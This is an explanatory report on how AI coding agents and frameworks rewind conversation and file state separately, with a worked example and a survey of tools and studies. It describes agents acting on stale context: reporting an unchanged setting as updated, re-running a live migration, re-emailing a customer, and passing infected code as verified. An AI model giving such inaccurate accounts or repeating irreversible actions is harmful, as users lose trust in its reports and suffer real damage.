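# When an AI Agent's Conversation and Its Files Are Rewound Separately

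## What does it mean to rewind an agent?

An AI agent is a language model that can use tools to read and edit files, run commands, query databases and send messages until it finishes a task or someone stops it. Rewinding an agent means returning some part of its work to an earlier point. The conversation records what the agent did and saw, while the effects of its work are in files, databases and other people's inboxes. Several widely used tools can rewind one without the other, which leaves the agent working from a record that no longer matches its surroundings.

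### How an agent works

Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, part of the developer documentation for the coding agent Claude Code, gives an example in which a user requests a fix for some failing tests. The model responds with a request to run the tests, a program runs them, and three fail. The model then requests the two relevant files and receives their contents. Next it requests an edit and another test run, after which all three tests pass. Its next response contains only text and no tool request, so the loop ends.

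The harness is the program that runs the tools. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) uses the word for all the code that runs between model calls, including the code that builds the prompt and shortens the history when it grows too long. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026), by an OpenAI engineer, describes how the company's harness appends each tool call's output to the prompt and then sends the entire history again. Each request is stateless, meaning that the server needs no record of earlier ones. GitHub's *Agent loop* describes the same routine for its command-line agent.

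*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) expresses the loop in symbols, given here with slightly different letters. The model picks an action u based on the conversation c. The action changes the world from w to w′ and returns an observation o. The harness adds u and o to the conversation, which becomes c′, and the cycle repeats. The choice of u depends only on c, so a change to w cannot affect what the model does next unless an observation reports it.

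An old tool result therefore shows only what the agent observed when the tool ran. *When Agent Context Goes Stale* (Liu, Fang and Qian, 2026) calls such results snapshots and contrasts them with live views. In its example, an agent maintaining a shop's code reads that free shipping starts at 100. Somebody then lowers the threshold in the file to 50. When asked whether an order of 60 ships free, the agent wrongly says no. The paper defines an observation as stale if it is still in the context but reading the same source again would now give a different result.

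The agent could have read the file again, and the same authors tested how often agents answer correctly in that position. They built 40 question-answering tasks in which a document contained an altered fact, waited until the agent had read it, and immediately restored the true text. The agents had tools for searching and reading, so they could have found the true text by checking again. On the unaltered documents, three recent models each answered all 40 questions correctly. After the switch, Claude Sonnet 5 answered 20 correctly, DeepSeek V4 Pro 24 and GLM 5.2 15. Because every change was timed to come just after the reading, these figures measure how much a stale observation hurts accuracy, but not how often observations go stale in ordinary work.

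Agents do not reliably check again when time has passed, either. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (Cheng, Soltani Moakhar et al., 2025) compared models with people on whether an assistant should call a tool again or answer from what it already had, given how much time had passed. Without timestamps, models matched the human answers about as often as random guessing would. With timestamps, no model scored above 65% on a scale where guessing gives 50%. Newer models may do better.

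A harness can help by noting changes in the context. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code adds a note when a file that the model read earlier changes on disk. The conversation and the files can also get out of sync in everyday use, without any rewind. The same documentation explains that when a user switches to another branch in the version-control system Git, the agent sees the new branch's files but its conversation history stays the same.

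### The two kinds of state

Conversation state means the messages, tool calls and tool results that the harness gives the agent as its record of the session. World state means everything the agent can act on: files, running programs, databases and outside services. The workspace is the part of the world state that contains the project files the agent works in. Shah and Kathrotia further distinguish the prompt, the full transcript stored outside it, and the memory an agent keeps across sessions, but the two categories are enough for most purposes.

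A checkpoint is a saved copy of part of the state, to which the session can later return. No checkpoint holds everything. *Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "recovery boundary" for the line between what a checkpoint restores and what it leaves alone. Its survey of existing systems found some that save only the conversation and the progress of the workflow, some that save project files, and some that save a whole virtual machine. Whatever lies outside the boundary restarts, comes back from another source, or, like the outside world, stays as it is.

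A conversation-only rewind returns the conversation to an earlier point and leaves the files as they are. A files-only rewind does the opposite, and a joint rewind returns both to the same earlier point. Claude Code offers all three in one menu, according to Anthropic's documentation. Liu and colleagues in effect tested a files-only rewind, since they restored a document after the agent had read the other version.

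### One session, sixteen combinations

The rest of this report uses one example, in which an agent works on a small web service over three turns. I use "turn" as Bolin does, to mean everything between a user's message and the agent's final reply. Anthropic and GitHub use it to mean a single model call and the tool calls that follow it.

At turn 1 the agent reads a settings file and finds timeout = 30. At turn 2 it changes the value to 60, renames a function, runs the tests and sees 12 of them pass. At turn 3 it runs a migration that changes the structure of the live database, and emails a customer to say the work is complete.

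The conversation is c0 before turn 1 and c1, c2 and c3 after turns 1, 2 and 3. The world at the same moments is w0, w1, w2 and w3. Four conversations and four worlds make sixteen pairs.

| | w0: timeout = 30 | w1: same as w0 | w2: timeout = 60, new function name | w3: also new database structure, email delivered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **c0:** the user's request | real | equivalent to real | never occurred | never occurred |
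| **c1:** also "timeout = 30" | equivalent to real | real | never occurred | never occurred |
| **c2:** also the edits and 12 passing tests | never occurred | never occurred | real | never occurred |
| **c3:** also the migration and the email | never occurred | never occurred | never occurred | real |

The session passed through the four pairs with matching indices. Two more are harmless because turn 1 only read a file, so w0 and w1 are the same world. The other ten never existed at the end of any turn, but a rewind that moves one index without the other can produce them.

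Suppose the user rewinds after turn 2. Rewinding only the conversation to the end of turn 1 gives (c1, w2), where the record has a timeout of 30 and the file has 60. Rewinding only the files gives (c2, w1), where the record has 60, the file has 30, and the 12 passing tests were run on code that is no longer in the workspace. Wu and colleagues describe the same kind of mismatch with more at stake. An agent removes malware from a repository, scans the result and records a pass. If recovery then restores the files from before the cleanup but keeps the scan record, the agent may release the infected version as verified, although nobody forged the files or the scan.

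A pair that never occurred does not necessarily contain a false statement. At (c0, w2), the conversation holds only the user's request, which no file can contradict. The agent is in roughly the same position as in a new session on a project that somebody else has already edited. It doesn't know about the edits and is liable to repeat them, but it isn't misinformed. The statement "timeout = 30" in c1 turns the mismatch into a stale belief, which is a statement that was true when the harness recorded it but is no longer true.

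A joint rewind after turn 2 returns to (c1, w1), a pair that did exist. Even this requires care in choosing the saved point. *SPROUT* (2026), a system for training coding agents that restarts them from saved points, accepts a point only if it saved the files after all of that turn's tool calls had finished and can recover the conversation up to and including the last result. After turn 3, the same rewind doesn't restore everything. Restoring the files brings back the old timeout and the old function name, but the database keeps its new structure and the customer still has the email, a combination that matches no column in the table.

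### Why people rewind

The most obvious reason to rewind an agent is to undo a mistake. Wu and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of enterprises in which 79% of respondents had reversed something an agent did. Rewinding can also succeed where repair fails. Zhuang and colleagues describe a task in which an agent had to repair Astropy, a Python library for astronomy, while leaving six deliberately broken test files untouched. The agent ran a catalogue program with the wrong setting, and the program overwrote all six. An agent that could only go forward made new broken files, but they differed from the originals, so it failed the task. Starting from scratch restored the originals but lost the finished repairs, and all 26 restarts failed. The agent with a rewind tool returned to the moment before the catalogue program ran, kept the repairs, and completed the task. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection*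 (2026) instructs its agents that going back usually takes less work than patching a bad run.

People also rewind to remove a misleading exchange from the context. In *The Cost of Failure*, Wang, An and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of such exchanges on a small model, Qwen3-8B. They paused it partway through simulated household tasks and inserted failed actions and their error messages into its context, leaving the simulated world unchanged. One failed action lowered the success rate by 4.3 to 4.7 percentage points, and three lowered it by 8.2 to 8.8. Some of the drop came from the added length, but the failures still lowered success by 1.9 to 3.8 points more than harmless insertions of the same length. Deleting one real failure from the history raised success by 2.0 to 2.5 points.

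Deletion alone may not be enough. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) reports that small models that had just seen a call fail repeated it token for token in 19% of cases, compared with none before the failure. It concludes that the context after a failure has to differ from the context before it in some way other than including the failed call. This is one reason some rewind systems leave a short note about the abandoned attempt. Both studies concern failed calls. Removing a failed call from the conversation creates no mismatch with the files if the call changed nothing, but removing a misleading exchange that included a successful edit can.

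Trying an alternative usually requires rewinding both the conversation and the files. A user who wants to compare two designs needs the files as they were before the first design and a conversation that does not assume it. Researchers who train agents do this on a large scale, starting many attempts from one saved point to avoid repeating the work that led there.

Crashes are different because nobody chooses what to keep. Wu, Chang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Crab* that long tasks can run to hundreds of turns, and that cheap cloud machines can disappear at short notice. In their tests with one crash per task, starting again from the beginning raised the median time to a solution by 55% with a live model. Recovering from a saved point avoids that delay, but a crash can destroy the machine the agent was working on without affecting the conversation, which the harness may store elsewhere.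 The session then resumes with the full conversation but only part of the machine's state.

The four reasons for rewinding involve different needs, which partly explains why tools offer separate rewinds. Someone who only wants to undo a bad edit doesn't want to lose an hour of useful discussion, and someone clearing a confused exchange may want to keep every file.

Companies also have a commercial reason to offer rewinds. Anthropic's *Enabling Claude Code to work more autonomously*, which announced the feature in September 2025, told users they could take on more ambitious tasks "knowing you can always return to a prior code state". It also said that checkpoints cover the agent's own edits, but not the user's edits or changes made by shell commands. Claude Code's documentation now names checkpoints and permissions as its two safety mechanisms, and relies on permissions for actions on remote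 systems because checkpoints cannot cover them. The more users rely on undo, the less reason they seem to have to approve each step, so overestimating what undo covers leads them to let the agent take irreversible actions unsupervised.

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) concludes that the existence of an undo command is "an insufficient justification for autonomy". It gives three requirements for exact restoration: somebody must have recorded the earlier state in full, the agent or whoever it acts for must already have the authority to write that state back, and no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the changed state in the meantime. The new timeout in the settings file can meet all three, but the email to the customer fails the last one however carefully the harness saved everything else. Even for files, the requirements leave out later edits by other people. In the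 paper's experiments, when a second person had edited a file after the agent did, restoring the saved copy erased that person's work in all eight trials.

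## What do today's tools put back, and what do they leave?

Products differ mostly in how much of the earlier state they save. Of the 12 checkpoint systems that Wu and colleagues examined, five save framework state, meaning the conversation and the workflow's progress. Four save the workspace, and three save a whole machine, including its memory and running programs, which takes more time and storage.

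### Frameworks that save the workflow

LangChain's LangGraph is a framework, a code library for developers who build their own agents. It arranges an agent as a graph whose nodes are steps such as a model call or a tool call. Each time a round of nodes finishes, LangGraph saves the messages, the intermediate results and the list of pending steps, but not the files that the nodes changed. A developer can return to any saved point and continue from there. According to LangChain's *Use time travel*, LangGraph keeps the results of the nodes before that point and reruns every later node, including model calls and requests to outside services, which may return different results.

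Suppose the example session ran on LangGraph, with the migration and the email as separate nodes. Replaying from the end of turn 2 would run the migration again on a database that already has the new structure, and send the customer a second email. If the developer had placed a request for human approval before the migration, that request would appear again, giving someone a chance to stop the repeat.

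CrewAI divides work into tasks for a team of agents and by default writes a checkpoint whenever a task finishes. After a restore, it skips the finished tasks and passes their saved outputs to the next one. This avoids repeating the tasks' effects, but the checkpoint doesn't contain any files they wrote, so those files must still exist. CrewAI also lists parts of the program that it doesn't restore. For example, guardrails, which check a task's output, still work after a restore if the developer wrote them as text, but not if they were written as functions. CrewAI warns about this when it writes the checkpoint, which may be long before anyone restores from it.

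Rewinding a session in Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK) restores the session's own state and its artifacts, which are files that ADK stores for the session. It does not restore state that belongs to the user or the whole application. An agent could therefore save a user's preference during a request, lose the request in a rewind, and still act on the preference. Google's *Rewind sessions for agents* makes developers responsible for restoring outside systems. It also advises against rewinding an active session, because ADK updates the state, the artifacts and the log in separate operations. An interruption between two of these operations could leave a mismatch even among the data that a rewind covers.

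*ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 agent frameworks and coding tools and found none that by itself ensures a tool call takes effect exactly once.

### Services that save the machine

E2B provides sandboxes, which are isolated cloud machines where agents can run programs. When the developer's code requests a snapshot, E2B captures the sandbox's files and memory, including running processes. To roll back, the developer starts a new sandbox from the snapshot. The original keeps running after the snapshot, so the developer also has to make sure nothing continues to use it.

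E2B suggests taking a snapshot before a risky step such as a database migration. That works if the database runs inside the sandbox, but a live database usually runs elsewhere. If the harness also runs outside the sandbox, on the developer's own server, the snapshot contains no messages, and returning to it amounts to a files-only rewind unless the developer also restores a saved conversation. A whole-machine snapshot can therefore restore less of the agent than a much smaller checkpoint that includes the conversation.

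Replit, a platform for building and hosting applications, saves the project files, installed packages, conversation, agent memory and database contents. However, its *Checkpoints and Rollbacks* explains that a rollback leaves the database unchanged unless the user selects it under additional options. Even then, Replit restores only the development database, and the production database has a separate procedure.

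### Coding tools that save the project files

Coding tools save files in one of two ways. Some copy a file just before the agent's edit tool changes it. Others snapshot the whole project folder, usually in a shadow Git repository, a version history kept apart from the project's own.

Claude Code copies individual files, creating a checkpoint at each prompt that starts a turn. Anthropic notes that these checkpoints miss changes made by shell commands and most edits by subagents, the helper agents that do part of a main agent's job. The exception is a type of skill (a packaged set of instructions) that runs in the foreground during the user's turn. Checkpoints also normally miss edits by the user or another session, unless those edits affect a file that the current session has also edited.

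A restore in Claude Code also skips symbolic links and hard links, which make one stored file appear in several places. Some people keep their configuration files this way, and the package manager pnpm uses hard links to put files into a project. Claude Code shows how many files it skipped but lists their names only in a debug log that the user must turn on beforehand. It keeps file copies for the 100 most recent checkpoints and by default deletes a session's copies about 30 days after saving the last one, so a rewind to an older point may restore no files.

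The Claude Agent SDK, a kit for building other agents on the same harness, has a function called rewindFiles, which Anthropic says restores files and leaves the conversation intact. One suggested use is for a program to call it automatically when a check fails and then stop the run. If the program later resumes that session without telling the agent about the rewind, the agent will have a record of edits that are no longer in the files, and this can happen without anyone choosing a partial rewind.

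Microsoft's editor VS Code restores files and conversation together, but Microsoft's *Review and revert agent changes* warns that this doesn't reverse terminal commands, network requests, deployments or changes to outside services. In some sessions, users can also undo pending edits without rewinding the conversation. Amazon's coding tool Kiro also restores both together, and Kiro's *Checkpoints and rewind*, updated in November 2026, says this is done "so the agent's understanding matches the restored file state". But Kiro doesn't track changes made by shell commands or by MCP tools, which are outside tools connected through the Model Context Protocol standard. If the agent has changed files in either way, its understanding may not match them after a restore.

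Restoring single files from saved copies can also remove too much. If a user edits a file by hand after Kiro has saved a copy of it, restoring the copy deletes those edits.

Cursor became Grok Build on November 30, 2026, but kept its agent harness, as Bonifacic reported in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026). The information about its checkpoints predates the new name. In 2025, Cursor said they cover the agent's changes but not manual edits. In the forum thread *Cursor 3*, the company explained that the tool creates a checkpoint at every prompt where the agent changes code. Cloud agents have no restore button, by design, according to a reply in *Restore Checkpoint not an option*. Zheng and colleagues list user reports that Cursor's undo also reverted the work of unrelated agents.

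Cline, a coding agent that runs inside an editor, saves a snapshot of the whole workspace to a shadow repository after every tool use, including shell commands. Cline's *Checkpoints* offers the same three choices as Claude Code and recommends restoring only the files when the discussion was useful but the code broke. It also says that "the cost of a mistake drops to nearly zero" and encourages users to let the agent proceed without approving each step. The claim about mistakes is fair for project files, but not for the migration and the email in the example.

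Google's command-line agent, Gemini CLI, has both kinds of checkpoint. Its rewind command can revert files, conversation or both, but covers only changes made by the agent's edit tools. Google's *Rewind* says that users who revert only the code may need to tell the model, so the correction depends on the user remembering to make it. A separate restore command uses a shadow repository. Google's *Checkpointing* says that each checkpoint saves the whole project, the conversation and the tool call about to run. Restoring brings back all three, and the user can then run the call again, change it or ignore it. This feature is off by default.

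Unlike the other tools, Hermes, a general-purpose agent from Nous Research, has a rollback command that returns files to whichever checkpoint the user picks but removes at most one turn from the conversation. Nous Research's *Checkpoints and /rollback* describes the removal as a way to keep the agent's context consistent with the restored files, but this works only when the checkpoint comes from the latest turn.

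In the example session, turn 3 changed no project files, so the newest checkpoint dates from turn 2, just before the agent edited the settings. If the user restores it after turn 3, the timeout returns to 30. Hermes then removes turn 3 from the conversation but keeps turn 2, including the timeout of 60 and the 12 passing tests. The user can avoid this mismatch by running the undo command for each unwanted turn before the rollback, which then restores the files without removing any more turns.

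It is hard to tell from a command's name whether it rewinds the conversation, the files, or both. In Hermes, /undo changes only the conversation, but according to Docker's documentation, /undo in its own agent changes only files. In Claude Code and Gemini CLI, /rewind opens a menu of choices. In Kiro's command-line version, /rewind starts a new conversation from an earlier turn and doesn't change the files.

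| Tool | What it saves | When it saves | What the user can restore | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Messages, intermediate results, pending steps | After each round of steps | Workflow state at any saved point | Files, running programs, outside services |
| CrewAI | Task progress, outputs, agent memory | When a task finishes, by default | Workflow state at a saved point | Files, outside services, guardrails written as functions |
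| Google ADK | Session state and artifacts | During the session | The session as it was before a chosen request | State shared across sessions, outside systems |
| E2B | Files and memory of a sandbox | When the developer's code asks | The whole sandbox, as a new one | Everything outside the sandbox |
| Replit | Files, conversation, agent memory, database | At milestones the agent reaches | Files and conversation together, database optional | Production database; development database unless selected |
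| Claude Code | Conversation, and files that its edit tools change | At each prompt that starts a turn | Files, conversation or both | Shell edits, most subagent edits, linked files |
| VS Code | Conversation and affected workspace files | Before each request | Both together; in some sessions, pending edits alone | Effects of terminal commands, outside services |
| Kiro | Conversation, and files that its edit tools change | At each prompt | Both together; in the editor, the last turn's files alone | Shell and MCP edits |
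| Cursor (now Grok Build) | The agent's edits | At each prompt where the agent changes code | Files | Manual edits, some subagent edits, cloud sessions |
| Cline | Task history and all workspace files | After each tool use | Files, task history or both | Running programs, files elsewhere, outside services |
| Gemini CLI, /rewind | Conversation, and files that its edit tools change | At each interaction | Files, conversation or both | Shell and manual edits |
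| Gemini CLI, /restore | Conversation, all project files, the next tool call | Before a file-editing tool runs, if switched on | All of it together | Files elsewhere, outside services |
| Hermes | Project files | Before file edits and certain destructive commands, if switched on | Files plus at most one turn, or the conversation alone | Earlier turns; by default, files that differ from its own last edit |

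### When "restore both" leaves a mixture

A user who never picks a partial option can still end up with a mismatch. Suppose that in turn 2 of the example, the agent is working in Claude Code and renames the function send_bill to send_invoice. One file, billing.py, defines the function, and another, routes.py, calls it.

The user's prompt creates a checkpoint. Claude Code saves a copy of billing.py before the agent changes it with the edit tool. The agent changes routes.py with `sed -i`, a shell command that replaces text directly in a file, and Claude Code saves no copy. The tests pass. The user then decides to discard the whole turn and selects "Restore code and conversation".

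| | Before turn 2 | After turn 2 | After restoring both |
|---|---|---|---|
| **billing.py** (edit tool) | defines send_bill | defines send_invoice | defines send_bill |
| **routes.py** (shell command) | calls send_bill | calls send_invoice | calls send_invoice |
| **Conversation** | turn 1 | turns 1 and 2 | turn 1 |

The restored code calls a function that doesn't exist. The code worked before and after the turn, and breaks only in this combination, which matches none of the worlds w0 to w3. The agent has also lost its record of the rename, so when it finds the broken call, it can't tell from the conversation that its own command caused it. If it had read routes.py during turn 1, its context would still show the old call, and the joint restore would have produced a stale belief.

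Whether a shell edit survives a rewind depends on whether the agent had already changed the file with the edit tool. If the agent had changed billing.py with the edit tool and then with sed, restoring the saved copy would have removed both changes. Anthropic documents this exception for the SDK. A user who remembers only that rewinds don't undo shell commands could therefore be wrong about whether a shell edit will survive.

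Gemini CLI's rewind command and Kiro also miss shell edits, so the same turn should leave the same mixture of restored and unrestored files. Cline should restore both files correctly if the user picks a snapshot from before the rename. Gemini CLI's restore command should too, because Gemini CLI saved the whole project before the agent edited billing.py.

Whether Hermes restores both files depends on an option. Its checkpoint contains the old versions of both, but its default rollback skips any file whose contents differ from what Hermes last wrote with its own edit tools. Nous Research designed this rule to protect the user's manual edits, but it also excludes files that the agent changed through the shell. Hermes would therefore restore billing.py, leave routes.py unchanged and list it among the user's "hand-edits". Adding --all to the command restores both files but also discards any real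 manual edits made to them since the checkpoint.

Subagents can leave some files restored and others not, even when no shell command was run. If the main agent changed billing.py and a subagent changed routes.py, Claude Code would normally restore only billing.py. A Cursor user reported the same behaviour in *Incomplete rollback to the checkpoint when working with subagents*. The company replied in the thread that this was a known issue, and the suggested workaround was to reset the files with Git.

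Git is the usual fallback, but it can only return what somebody has committed. In *Antigravity's Python rewrite command emptied dozens of source files*, _Z11 reported that the agent in Google's coding tool Antigravity ran a Python command that opened each file for writing before reading it, which emptied about 54 source files. A build had succeeded before the command ran, so it didn't show whether the remaining files were intact. The undo button had no visible effect and gave no error. _Z11 recovered the project from Git but lost the uncommitted work. Undo may have failed because it didn't track the command's changes, but nobody in the thread established the cause, and the person who replied for Google couldn't reproduce the problem. In *Bug Report*, another user described a different defect in which Antigravity's undo deleted files that the agent had modified. Google later said it had resolved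 that defect.

A turn that changes files only through the shell gives the user even fewer choices. If the agent had used sed for the whole rename, and no later turn had used the edit tool, Claude Code would have no tracked changes to revert, so its menu would hide both options that restore code. The user could still restore the conversation, but that would remove the agent's record of the rename and leave the rename in the files.

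## What happens when the conversation goes back but the files do not?

Shah and Kathrotia point out that removing turns from the prompt does not undo a file write or a request already sent. If the user in the example session rewinds only the conversation, from the end of turn 3 to the end of turn 1, the result is the pair (c1, w3). The agent's record then contains a timeout of 30 and no mention of a rename, a migration or an email, but the timeout is now 60 and all three have happened.

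Some users choose to rewind the conversation without the files, and others do it by accident. When a Cursor user edited an earlier message, the tool could show a dialog with the option "Continue without reverting". In the forum thread *Stop throwing the "continue without revert changes" when nothing has changed* (2026), one user complained that the dialog appeared even when the agent hadn't touched any files. The company confirmed the problem and suggested clicking that option if nothing had changed. People who get used to clicking it may also do so when there are changes to revert. *Auto applies code changes without approve, Discard changes doesnt work* describes another user, who asked Cursor to discard all changes up to a checkpoint. The chat went back but the files stayed modified, which the company called a bug. A user who doesn't notice that the files stayed modified won't know to warn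 the agent.

### The agent's next steps

According to Anthropic, after Claude Code restores a conversation, it puts the selected message back in the input box, where the user can edit it or send it again. In the example, that message is the request from turn 2. Suppose the user changes the number and asks the agent to set the timeout to 90 and rename send_bill to send_invoice.

The agent already has the settings file in its context, so it may plan the edit without opening the file. Claude Code's edit tool takes a piece of existing text and its replacement. Anthropic explains that the existing text must match the file exactly, including spaces. When the agent asks to replace "timeout = 30", the tool doesn't find that text and the edit fails. The agent then has to read the file again, finds 60, and changes it to 90.

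The edit failed only because the agent quoted a line that had changed. If the agent had quoted an unchanged line to add a new setting below it, the edit would have succeeded. In such cases, Claude Code adds a note to the result telling the agent that the file contains other changes.

A shell command may give no warning. If the old text is missing, `sed -i 's/timeout = 30/timeout = 90/'` changes nothing but still exits with a success code. The agent could then tell the user that the timeout is 90 when it is still 60. Writing out the whole file is riskier. If the agent starts from the copy in its context and changes one line, it also returns every other line to its state at turn 1, which deletes any later work in that file.

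For the rename, the agent searches for send_bill and finds nothing. It may then find send_invoice and realise that the work is done, or it may decide that the function is missing and write a new send_invoice at the end of billing.py. If the service is written in Python, the second function replaces the first without an error, and the rest of the program starts using the new version, even if it leaves out things the original did.

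If the agent repeats the migration, the result depends on how the migration was written. Many migration tools record which migrations have run and skip those. A plain command to add a column fails because the column already exists. But a command that converts prices from euros to cents will multiply them by 100 a second time without causing an error. The agent may also email the customer again.

| Next step at (c1, w3) | What happens | How the agent finds out |
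|---|---|---|
| Reads the settings file before planning | It sees 60 | By rereading |
| Replaces "timeout = 30" with the edit tool | The edit fails | From the error |
| Makes the same replacement with sed | Nothing changes, and the command succeeds | It doesn't |
| Writes the whole settings file from its old copy | Later changes disappear | It doesn't, unless the tool checks for stale reads |
| Adds send_invoice to billing.py | The new function replaces the old one | It doesn't, unless a test fails |
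| Adds a database column that exists | The command fails | From the error |
| Converts prices to cents again | Prices are 100 times too high | It doesn't |

Whether the agent notices that the files no longer match the conversation depends on its next action. If the action starts by reading the current state, the agent sees the mismatch before doing any harm. An action that requires the old state usually fails, and the agent learns from the error. Appending text, overwriting a file and multiplying a column all run without error in either state, so they don't reveal the mismatch.

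Even an agent that rereads everything can get a request wrong if the request refers to the old state. If an agent receives "double the timeout" again after the timeout has already been doubled to 60, it will write 120, because the file shows only the current value.

Errors don't always lead to a recovery either. *Feedback That Backfires* found that small models often repeated a failed call exactly. An agent could likewise keep sending the same outdated edit despite the error.

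Some evidence suggests that agents check before they write. In *Ring-0 by Default*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when another party edits a file between an agent's read and its write. They ran one model, gpt-6.1-sol, in Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Gemini CLI. The other party's edit survived in all 99 valid runs, because the model either reread the file or appended to it. The agents tested by Liu and colleagues did much worse, often answering questions from a stale document. However, the models and tasks were different, and an agent about to change a file has more reason to open it than one answering a question.

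The 99 runs are less reassuring for rewinds than they look, because the experiment counted appending as a good outcome. Appending keeps another person's edit safe, but after a conversation-only rewind it can also duplicate a function the agent has already written.

In one report, *Losing context and overwriting files with stale state*, a Cursor user wrote that the agent had lost some of its recent conversation and the application had then overwritten files with old content. The user suspected that this happened after a message failed to send, but couldn't reproduce it. The company asked for more details, and the thread closed without anyone establishing a cause.

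### Who changed the file?

An agent that rereads the settings file learns that the timeout is 60, but it still has no record of setting it. To the agent, the most natural explanation is that the user set it.

Claude Code's messages may encourage this conclusion. Piebald's *Claude Code System Prompts*, a collection of text extracted from the program, includes a notice titled "File modified by user or linter". (A linter is a program that checks code for mistakes and sometimes corrects them.) If Claude Code sends this notice after a rewind, the agent receives the correct file contents but is told that the user or a linter made the changes it made itself.

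Authorship matters because some harnesses give the agent different rules for changes it made itself. Zed's *Leaked Prompts* includes the code editor's instruction "Do not overwrite, remove, or revert changes you did not make", with an exception for explicit requests. A prompt in the Dart programming language's source repository lets an agent revert its own changes if they caused an error. If the rename in turn 2 was faulty, an agent with its full history could undo it under either rule, but one that has lost turn 2 would have reason to leave the fault in place because the rename would seem to be somebody else's work.

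The agent can also make the opposite mistake and treat its earlier work as a bug. This seems most likely when the old value also appears in an instruction. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) studied 40 projects in which the instruction file described a convention that the code no longer followed. The two agents tested followed the outdated file in most choices. The paper attributes this to the harness, which presents the file as an instruction but the code only as tool output. In c1, "timeout = 30" is also tool output, so the finding doesn't apply directly. It would apply if the project's instruction file also gave the timeout as 30, and might extend to a user's message that did. The agent could then "correct" the setting back to 30.

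### Checks before an edit and notices after a change

Several harnesses require an agent to read a file before editing it. *Orchestral AI* (2026) describes a framework for building agents whose edit tool rejects changes to any file the agent hasn't read in the current conversation. The tool also stores a hash, a short fingerprint of the file's contents, and refuses the edit if the file has changed since the last read. The error message includes the times of the read and the change, along with an instruction to read the file again. The agent in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) instead rejects an edit if the file's modification time is more than 50 milliseconds after the last read.

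Claude Code's rules for changing unread files depend on the model. Anthropic says Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and older models must always read a file before editing or overwriting it. Newer models can usually change an unread text file if the read tool is available and reading the file wouldn't require the user's permission.

These checks cover only some of the ways to change a file. Li and colleagues tested what each harness would block by replacing the model with a script that issued the tool calls directly. Claude Code's write tool rejected a write based on a stale read, but the write tools in Codex CLI and Gemini CLI overwrote the newer content. A shell command overwrote the newer content in all three.

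The checks can also miss the effects of a rewind, because they look for changes that the agent didn't make. Suppose the agent reads the settings file at 10:00 and edits it at 10:20. To let the agent edit the file again without rereading it, the harness treats the 10:20 version as one the agent has seen and updates its record to 10:20. At 10:40 the user rewinds the conversation to the end of turn 1. If the harness leaves its record alone, the file's modification time still matches the recorded time and the check passes, although the conversation contains only the text from 10:00.

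The check would work if the rewind also returned the record to 10:00, because the harness would detect that the file had changed. Orchestral AI keeps its record alongside the conversation's context, which should make it easier to restore both together. If the rewind instead erased the record, older Claude models would have to read the file before changing it, but newer ones could overwrite it without reading it. Li and colleagues tested edits by another party, not rewinds, so their result doesn't show which of these happens in Claude Code.

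Notices about changed files depend on the same kind of record, since Claude Code sends them for files that the model has read. At (c1, w3) the conversation contains only the settings file, so even working notices wouldn't mention the rename in billing.py. According to AI Productivity's *Claude Code Gets Smarter About File Changes It Couldn't Show You*, if other changed files have used up the room for details, the notice includes only the fact that the file changed and an instruction to reread it if necessary. Neither the notices nor the edit checks cover the database or the email.

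### Keeping the code and dropping the discussion

Despite these problems, there are good reasons to rewind only the conversation. A user may have spent an hour with the agent on a wrong theory about a bug and still ended up with working code. The user could reasonably want to clear the theory and the failed attempts from the context but keep the code.

Reverting the code automatically can be worse for these users. One Cursor user reported in *Editing a previous chat message in agent mode wipes work without warning* that they edited an earlier message and lost the code written since. The company replied that this was intentional, agreed that a warning would help, and suggested duplicating the chat from that message to preserve the code.

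Zhuang and colleagues' agents succeeded only half as often when the system rewound the conversation without the files. But those agents were trying to escape failed attempts, so the files left behind were the ones they needed to remove. The experiment doesn't show what happens when a user rewinds only the conversation to keep good code.

A conversation-only rewind is safe if the agent rereads whatever it relies on, or if somebody tells it what the rewind kept. Rereading is enough for most questions about the files. In a project that uses Git, `git diff` also lists uncommitted edits to tracked files. It doesn't show the migration or the email, so the user has to mention those. In the example, the next message could begin: "I kept the current files. The timeout is now 60 and send_bill is now send_invoice. The migration has already run on the live database and the customer has been emailed,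 so don't repeat either. Read each file before you change it."

Rewinding to c0 instead of c1, or starting a new session, removes the old copy of the settings file from the conversation, along with the stale belief. But it also removes more of the useful discussion and doesn't stop the agent from repeating the migration.

Users who only want to shorten the context can avoid most of the problem with Claude Code's "Summarize from here" option, which replaces the later messages with a summary and leaves the files as they are. Anthropic says users can add instructions to focus the summary, so they could ask for a list of the files the agent changed and the commands it ran.

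## What happens when the files go back but the conversation does not?

Suppose that at the end of turn 3, the user in the example session restores only the project files to their state at the end of turn 1. The timeout is 30 again and the function has its old name, send_bill. The agent still has all of c3, in which it changed both and saw 12 tests pass. The pair (c3, w1) describes this state only for the project files, since the database keeps its new structure and the customer still has the email.

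Several tools let users rewind only the files. Claude Code's menu calls this "Restore code", and Kiro's editor has a Revert button for the latest turn's files. The coding tool Qoder has a "Restore files only" option, although it restores both the files and the conversation by default.

Undoing an agent's changes with Git also rewinds only the files, because Git doesn't touch the conversation. In *Revert changes not actually reverting*, Sam reported that the revert button in a late May 2026 version of Cursor didn't undo the changes to the code. The company confirmed the bug and suggested committing before each session and running `git checkout .` to discard the agent's changes. That command leaves behind any new files the agent created, because Git isn't tracking them yet.

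The Claude Agent SDK can also rewind files without sending the agent a message. According to Anthropic's *file checkpointing*, a successful rewind from the command line prints a confirmation and exits without sending a prompt.

### Content, progress and verification

The conversation c3 now contains stale beliefs of three kinds, and the agent would have to do something different to discover each of them.

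| Kind of belief | In the conversation | After the rewind | How the agent could find out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | The timeout is 60 and the function is send_invoice | The timeout is 30 and the function is send_bill | By reading the files |
| Progress | The work of turn 2 is finished | The work is missing | By comparing the plan with the files |
| Verification | 12 tests passed | The tests ran on different code | By running the tests again |

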